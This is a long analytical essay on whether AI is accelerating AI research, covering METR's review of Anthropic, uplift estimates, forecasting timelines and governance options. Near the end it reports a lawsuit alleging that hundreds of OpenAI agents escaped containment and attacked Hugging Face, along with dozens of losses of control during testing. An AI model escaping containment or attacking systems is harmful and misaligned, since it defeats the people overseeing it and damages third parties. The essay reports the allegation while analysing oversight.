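Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

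Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

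Other estimates were lower still. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### A second look at the graph

Mowshowitz writes that, based only on the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's chart also includes models that Anthropic used internally and never released, and a one-off jump alone doesn't fit the scores when these are included.

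The forum user dprkay, whose redrawn chart combines a jump with a steeper slope, also tested a later start to the acceleration. A new model takes time to speed up research, because researchers have to learn to use it and the next model takes months to train. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview gives a slope 1.69 times the old one, close to the 1.63 without the delay.

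Two of the internal models on the chart may not be independent data points. dprkay noticed that they share dates with public models, and took them to be versions of the same pretrained networks. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate.

dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is what a strengthening feedback loop would produce. It is also what a person might see in a dozen noisy points after expecting to see it, and dprkay lists noise among the possible explanations.

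### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's doubling as given and calculates in three steps how much uplift would explain it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step is from overall progress to software. Effective compute grows through both training compute and compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Write m for the overall speed-up and s for the share of normal growth that comes from software. Software must then advance faster by a factor of

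x = 1 + (m − 1) / s

With m = 2, x is 3 if software normally supplies half of the growth and 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3, because the speed-up may be a little less than double and AI may not have caused all of it. The value of x depends heavily on software's share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold growth in training compute and threefold gains from algorithms. With those figures, software supplies only about 41 per cent of the growth and x is about 3.5.

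This step also assumes that the benchmark index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic has found ways to raise its scores without a matching gain in effective compute, software progress has sped up by less than the formula implies.

The second step is from software to labour. Finding compute multipliers takes both researchers and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the sense that

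research effort = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, doubling research effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. A table shows how much the result depends on the starting number.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Software progress must be faster by | Labour must be greater by |
|---|---|---|
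| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

All of these overall speed-ups are within or close to the range that METR said would not surprise it, and the labour required varies roughly tenfold across them.

The result also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour's weight were a third, as its share of developers' costs suggests, doubling research effort would take eight times the labour and tripling it would take 27 times. If labour were a poor substitute for experiments, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. So if AI labour has tripled the pace of software progress, experiments must be less of a bottleneck than the most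 pessimistic estimates imply.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, while its human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Because this has gone on for several months, Cotra thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

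Cotra gives no figures for this step in the main argument, so those used here are illustrative. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year, and that research effort must also triple each year to hold that pace, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues found. After six months at double speed, efficiency is √3, or about 1.7, times higher than it would have been. Research effort must then also be 1.7 times higher, and labour three times higher, which raises the bottom of Cotra's range from 4 to 12. Six months at triple speed would raise the top of the range from 9 to 81. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that, so either the speed-up in software is closer to twofold than threefold, or the fast period has been short, or the equation overstates how quickly ideas run out.

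Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and so does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. Giving each researcher ten assistants would usually have a smaller effect, because ten people get in each other's way and rarely do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one person. Anthropic probably could not have sped up that much by hiring any number of people.

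Cotra finds some support in informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that internal models made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa writes that staff voted with emoji on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The result is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Cotra's inputs could have given 3 or 30.

### Code output

The other way to estimate uplift is to start from what researchers produce. *When AI builds itself* contains Anthropic's best-known figures. Claude's share of the code that the company adds rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80 per cent by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

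The share of code written by AI is close to useless as a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still have work to do. The eightfold figure is better, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times the code would mean if every line were still worth as much as before. Kwa (2026) uses the formula

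U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI gives no help at all with the rest of the job. It depends heavily on β, for which Kwa has only a rough figure from asking around. If researchers had spent 30 per cent of their time on code, U would be about 1.9, and at 70 per cent it would be about 4.3.

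The uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding and more on whatever held them up, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster per hour to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of their day coding, and an hourly speedup of less than five times would be enough.

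A bigger problem is that the new lines may be less valuable than the old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in lines by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with code where mistakes are serious, which gives an uplift of around 2.

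Some of the code that AI now writes would not have been worth writing before. Kwa's colleagues have made web pages for watching their agents at work and redone a whole project's statistics to check one number. A more useful example comes from Anthropic, where Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But the company had long put the job off, so it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time to them.

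Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, though others at METR disagree. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to 2.5 gives software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This matches the low end of METR's range much better than the headline figure. However, the data are from the spring, and Anthropic has had stronger models since. The eightfold figure was also rising fast, having been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

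In September Anthropic published another measure, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is a better indication of how much AI speeds up research than a count of lines, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. The quarter that Claude leads could be the easiest, and the rest would then still determine how long the research takes.

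### What people say and what a stopwatch says

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had judged that a staff survey was little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and framing, and partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

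In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown that sceptics still cite was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who had little experience with them and knew their own code very well. It is harder to dismiss the finding that those developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their estimate of 12 should be 8, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. However, there is no particular reason to expect the error to be the same size, and nobody has measured it at an AI company.

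METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably getting a speed-up by then. Returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. The estimates were probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and either refused to take part or held back the tasks on which it would help them most. Kwa adds that a wide range of engineers and researchers surveyed by METR reported a roughly twofold uplift.

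The most reliable method, the randomised trial, therefore stopped working at about the time the speedup became large. A company could still run one by paying its staff to work without AI in randomly chosen weeks, but it would lose a lot of work while competing with its rivals.

### Testing the loop directly

Researchers can also test whether AI systems can improve AI without human help. Anthropic runs a small test of this kind on every new model, giving Claude code that trains a small network and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the test sets a fixed goal and scores only speed, so it doesn't measure how well a model decides what to work on.

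Weco, an AI company, came closer to a true feedback loop with AIDE², in which an AI research agent works on improving an AI research agent. In eight days it found seven improvements worth keeping. This is a case of AI improving AI with little human help, but it doesn't prove that the improved agent is any better at finding the next improvement, which a runaway loop would require. Researchers could test this by giving the first and last versions the same starting code and budget, then comparing how much each improves the code. Seven improvements are also too few to tell whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

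AI agents have had mixed results on more open-ended research. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

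The agents in the NeurIPS study that Salvaggio cites did far worse at everything except the engineering, probably because they had to work out for themselves whether their ideas had worked. Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and written a measure of success, so every agent could see whether its last idea had succeeded. Judging success is also a problem in programming, on a smaller scale. METR's *Notes* mention a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass an automatic test.

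Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to make a bad decision, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64 per cent figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The rise over five months is more informative, provided that Claude compared the choices fairly.

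### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on open language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which friction reduces the gains from each round. He argues that AI can automate only a narrow part of research well, and that extra agents increasingly repeat each other's work. The chips and money to run them are limited, and people inside a company still have to agree on who gets them. He expects progress to stay fast, but without the compounding gains in Good's argument.

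The evidence from inside the companies fits much of this description. If an uplift of 4 to 10 times only doubles the rate of progress, much of the uplift is being lost. Some of the inputs also can't keep growing at their present rate. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the top tenth of the company's researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if this use costs OpenAI only a tenth of that, a few more doublings would make it unaffordable.

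Anthropic replies to objections like this one, though it doesn't mention Lambert. It argues that great new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. If people only chose directions and Claude did everything else, each person could steer far more research than before. Anthropic adds that judgement may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns.

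The first part of that reply convincingly explains why research has sped up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will compound. If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of researchers' time today and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but research would then stop accelerating until AI could choose directions too.

A self-improvement loop can also lose a lot at each step and still speed up. In the growth model, it speeds up if each improvement leads to more than enough extra research to produce the next one, after all the losses. Lambert's frictions reduce that extra research, but nobody has shown that they reduce it below what the next improvement requires. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck counts against his view for the coming year, but the supporting evidence is among the material Anthropic redacted, so outsiders,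 including Lambert, can't examine it.

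## What each model implies for forecasts

A forecaster who expects specialised systems to do most tasks can't give a single date for advanced AI. Reading X-rays, checking contracts and proving theorems will each have their own date, possibly decades apart. If general systems improve by steps, it makes more sense to track one index of overall ability and estimate when it will reach the human level, although someone has to decide what score that is. If AI improves AI, its ability at most jobs hardly matters to the forecast at first. The forecaster needs to estimate when AI will take over AI research, and how long it will then take to surpass people at everything else.

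Two people who give different years for "AGI" may not disagree, because they may mean different events. Mowshowitz lists other events whose dates people confuse with the arrival of AGI, such as when AI first has some effect on the physical world and when human decisions stop making a difference.

### One trend, three sets of dates

Even one trend can give very different dates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that METR's time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in December 2026 and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

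T = 3.6 × (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1) months

or simply 3.6 × n months if q is 1. A working month of 160 hours is two doublings away, a working year of 2,000 hours is about 5.6 away, and ten working years are about nine away. The 15 per cent in the table is an invented figure.

| Path | One working month | One working year | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing: each doubling takes 15 per cent longer | July 2027 | April 2029 | December 2031 |
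| Constant: every doubling takes 3.6 months | July 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Shortening: each doubling takes 15 per cent less time | June 2027 | February 2028 | June 2028 |

On the shortening path, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is not a literal prediction, but it shows how much depends on a small assumption about the curve. The paths reach a horizon of one working month within about five weeks of each other, so next summer's data will barely help to choose between them. After a full year, the horizons would be about 300, 400 and 770 hours, and METR would need many tasks of that length to distinguish the paths.

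A forecaster also has to choose a starting point. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move the constant path's dates by about four months. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 delays them by seven to nine months. If the trend fell back to its old seven-month doubling, it would not reach a working year until March 2030. *METR Time Horizons* drew a curve on which that slowdown was complete by the end of 2026, but the slowdown hasn't happened so far.

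Forecasts about real work may need a much bigger correction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark projections with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at the constant rate, and Naam finds that it is growing. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and has had to answer the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. Still, the later dates in the table are probably better predictions of when AI will do a researcher's job.

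### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast from the self-improvement model is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true because one year can be more likely than any other even if the event will probably happen after it.

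*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) scored the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Both had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they published their spreadsheet. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become 32, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Scores on a programming benchmark had risen more slowly than predicted, and OpenAI's revenue slightly faster. As more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and by August to between 70 and 90 per cent.

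The AI Futures Project now forecasts with a computer model and revises its dates every few months. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

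| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full coding automation: Kokotajlo's median is 2029, Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the forecasters expect it in 2027. AI better than top experts at virtually everything: 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

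The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance to a date before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance to a date after October 2070.

Some of the revisions came from new data and others from reinterpreting the data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April Kokotajlo cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the current rate of progress, that change alone brings the forecast forward by nearly six months.

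By August the group had found a measure that depends less on such choices. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the uplift, or speed-up, that AI gives to programmers. The simple version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The 3.6-month doubling time that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest moves the date to November 2027. Keeping the five-month doubling time but starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest believable value, moves it to the spring of 2030.

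METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's dates more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They tried several ways of updating, one of which discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate and left a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

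The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### Why 2027 may be too early

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability appeared above, at first endorsed METR's findings but later reconsidered. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. It doesn't address the step that sceptics mostly doubt, from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that is superhuman at everything. They doubt this step because other fields may need data that nobody has collected.

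Tadepalli also distrusts the large uplifts that researchers report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The check is clever because people probably think harder about losing colleagues than about picking a multiple. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the uplift compared with no AI must be higher, and Anthropic's staff might answer differently.

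Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field is also some evidence against the self-improvement model. Tadepalli had thought the company could no longer compete because its rivals seemed to have better internal models to do research with. If those models gave a decisive advantage, the gap between the companies' public models should have widened, but it closed.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the METR report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than Davidson expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until superintelligence, because that depends on how strong the feedback loop is on a fixed stock of chips. A forecaster could therefore predict automation two years earlier and hardly change the predicted date of superintelligence.

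### Clark, OpenAI and Cotra

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that there is at least a 60 per cent chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* summarises his evidence, which is that AI can write almost any program, do core tasks of AI development and manage teams of other AIs. The essay also reports a reply by Arun Rao, who points out that automating pieces of AI research is not the same as running the whole process that produces a frontier model. Rao cites a test in which AI had to recreate large, complex programs and finished none of them. The essay considers this weak evidence, because the best model got most of the way on most of the programs and AI usually masters such tests within months. Rao's general point is stronger than his example,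 because training a frontier model involves decisions that no benchmark includes.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might fail completely. These dates are targets rather than forecasts. A company can announce a target to attract staff and investors, so the dates are better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do than of what will happen. Meeting them wouldn't mean removing people from the research. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

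Cotra's date is the earliest, and it starts from the rough estimate of a tenfold uplift at Anthropic. If better models raise that uplift further and the gains compound, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. Each round depends on the one before, so a modest error in the starting uplift grows. Given the earlier estimates of how much experiments can slow research, a year looks closer to the fast end of the plausible range than to the middle.

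Experts take the mechanism seriously even when they doubt the forecast dates. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 23 said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). They said only that it could happen, and the interviews don't provide a probability. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* starts from the same possibility, that many years of progress might happen in months. It suggested that if recent trends continue, AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. The constant path in the table reaches three working months in January 2028.

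### Why adoption might take decades

All of these dates are for what AI can do, and its effects on work and wealth could come much later. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restate the best-known case for this view, which they first made in an essay earlier that year. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, about as electricity did, and they don't use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable.

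Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern as electricity in factories. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came a generation later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. With AI, somebody has to turn a capable model into a product, and then people have to reorganise their work around it. They will do so slowly and under regulation where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

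Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence lies on a single scale, with chimpanzees below people and superintelligence far above. They argue that people owe most of their power to tools and that AI is another tool, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. If they are right, a forecaster can't just extend an index past "human level", because better AI also raises what people can do. The argument holds only while people add something to what AI can do alone. In chess, people once improved a program's play by working with it, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help.

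Narayanan applied this reasoning to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI can do. He argued that delegating tasks is different from automating them, and that automating every task would still not automate the whole process. People would be left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Software is the precedent, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. A study from October supports him. It found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review the code, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

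This describes 2026 well but is less convincing as a prediction, because reviewing code and connecting tasks are skills too, and developers are training AI in both. A company that runs its own research can also reorganise much faster than a hospital.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, Cotra raised a related worry with Narayanan. AI companies might use their systems mainly for AI research and chip design, and not bother to build a good personal assistant, since that would be far easier after a burst of progress. The economy would then look normal until shortly before it changed completely. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if an agent could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, or if AI companies gave AI wide authority internally, for example over large purchases or as the leader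 of a team. He replied that both would be very strong evidence.

That is a more useful test than economic growth, which can't yet distinguish between the two views. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found no large effects on GDP or employment as of October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown very fast, to an annual rate of $100 billion by July, but this was less than 0.1 per cent of world output. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7 per cent of work tasks. We would expect numbers like these in an early year if adoption takes decades, but also if AI companies were making rapid progress in private.

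### Which forecasts have come true

The worst misses have included forecasts for single tasks. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Todd also forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on a set of hard mathematics questions with known answers by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

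Forecasts that followed an index have done better, and have mostly erred by being too slow. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March Cotra had called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the horizon is now about 40 hours. Todd made a similar mistake by setting many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used data from 14 reasoning models to convert general test scores into time horizons, and predicted 16 hours for Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's later lower bound is consistent with this prediction, though it can't confirm the exact figure.

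People who expected sudden leaps have sometimes been too early. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, and progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Company leaders were also too optimistic, though by less than their critics supposed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

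*AI 2027* has a better record than most forecasts of its period, but its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But AI Forecast Ledger also quotes a report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below earlier projections.

Some forecasters on both sides of the argument about self-improvement correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The self-improvement model differs from the other two in predicting that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research. That prediction has not yet been tested, but the AI Futures Project's dates imply that a test could begin in 2027. Outsiders will be able to judge the prediction only if the companies let them see whether people or AI are doing the research.

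## What each model implies for governance

Governments have to decide what to regulate before anyone knows which model is right. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described three models of advanced AI. The model people accept affects where they direct money and attention.

In the superintelligence perspective, one AI agent, or a few, would be far more capable than any person. This perspective is most useful if takeoff is fast. Policy based on it focuses on the safety work of the few groups likely to build such a system and on stopping a race between them, because a company in a winner-take-all race has a reason to cut corners. Somebody also has to settle who controls the system afterwards, a task Dafoe compares to writing a constitution.

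In the ecology perspective, there is a wide variety of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Dafoe gives Drexler's model as one example. In Dafoe's last perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that can change wages and the military balance even if no single system is very clever.

The ecology and general-purpose views draw attention to what Dafoe calls structural risk, where harm is hard to blame on any one person. The combustion engine, for example, brought urban sprawl, new ways of waging war and climate change. AI could likewise make surveillance cheap or reduce workers' share of income without anybody breaking a rule. Safety policy usually focuses on misuse and accidents, where somebody could have acted better shortly before the harm. Reducing structural risk would depend on competition law, taxation and arms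 control as much as on changes in AI laboratories.

Dafoe's perspectives match the three models only loosely. The ecology view fits specialised systems, and the superintelligence view fits self-improvement. None of the perspectives is specifically about general systems that improve somewhat with each release, which is roughly what companies went on to build.

### Rules for uses and sectors

If specialised systems come to do most work, many of them will do jobs that a regulator already oversees. A medical regulator can demand trials of a system that reads scans, and a bank supervisor can examine one that approves loans. The European Union's AI Act also regulates partly by use. It puts strict requirements on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, whoever built the underlying model.

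Misuse also has natural checkpoints. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the screening works equally well whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence.

Rules by sector are much worse at catching a gradual loss of human influence. Suppose every bank in a country passes an audit of its AI loan officer. None of the audits would reveal that people no longer set lending policy at any bank. Dafoe calls the process value erosion, in which competition pushes everyone to give up whatever lowers their performance, which may include human control. To notice this loss of influence, a government would need figures for the whole economy, such as how many decisions people still make and how often they overrule a machine.

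AI research is also missing from the usual lists of risky uses. In Drexler's model, the services that build other services drive progress in all the rest, yet no agency licenses them. Even a government that fully accepted his model would still need to monitor the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### Rules for general models

When one model can do many different jobs, it makes little sense for many agencies to test it separately. The AI Act therefore also has rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

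A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^25 calculations today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, so a threshold of 10^25 will no longer cover it. The largest training runs also grow about fivefold a year, so the threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

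*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that frontier AI laws assume capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss from 2023 to late 2025 supports this. Pretraining then sped up again in 2026, so a law that had switched entirely to measuring reasoning would have been out of date within about a year.

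The case for correcting the rules after each release depends on successive models being close in ability. Regulators see what the last model did wrong and adjust the rules before the next one, which can't be much worse. The approach also depends on how fast regulators adjust. If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, a rule that takes 18 months to revise will first apply to models with between 30 and 160 times the effective compute of those that prompted the revision.

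### Looking inside before release

If AI improves AI, the most important changes happen before there is anything to release. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, and that outsiders may not notice even a dramatic acceleration. It compares them to a bystander watching two racing cars, one at 200 miles an hour and one at 300, who can tell only that both are very fast.

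Harm can also happen before release. A lawsuit by California's attorney general alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges at least 80 losses of control during testing.

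Some law already covers developers' internal use of AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, though the developers write the assessments themselves.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a more specific threshold, the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress, and the company has said that it may imminently meet it. The threshold is hard to apply because only the part of the speed-up attributable to AI counts. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's part amounts to a doubling. If AI causes half of it, the overall pace has to triple. People who accept the same benchmark scores could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

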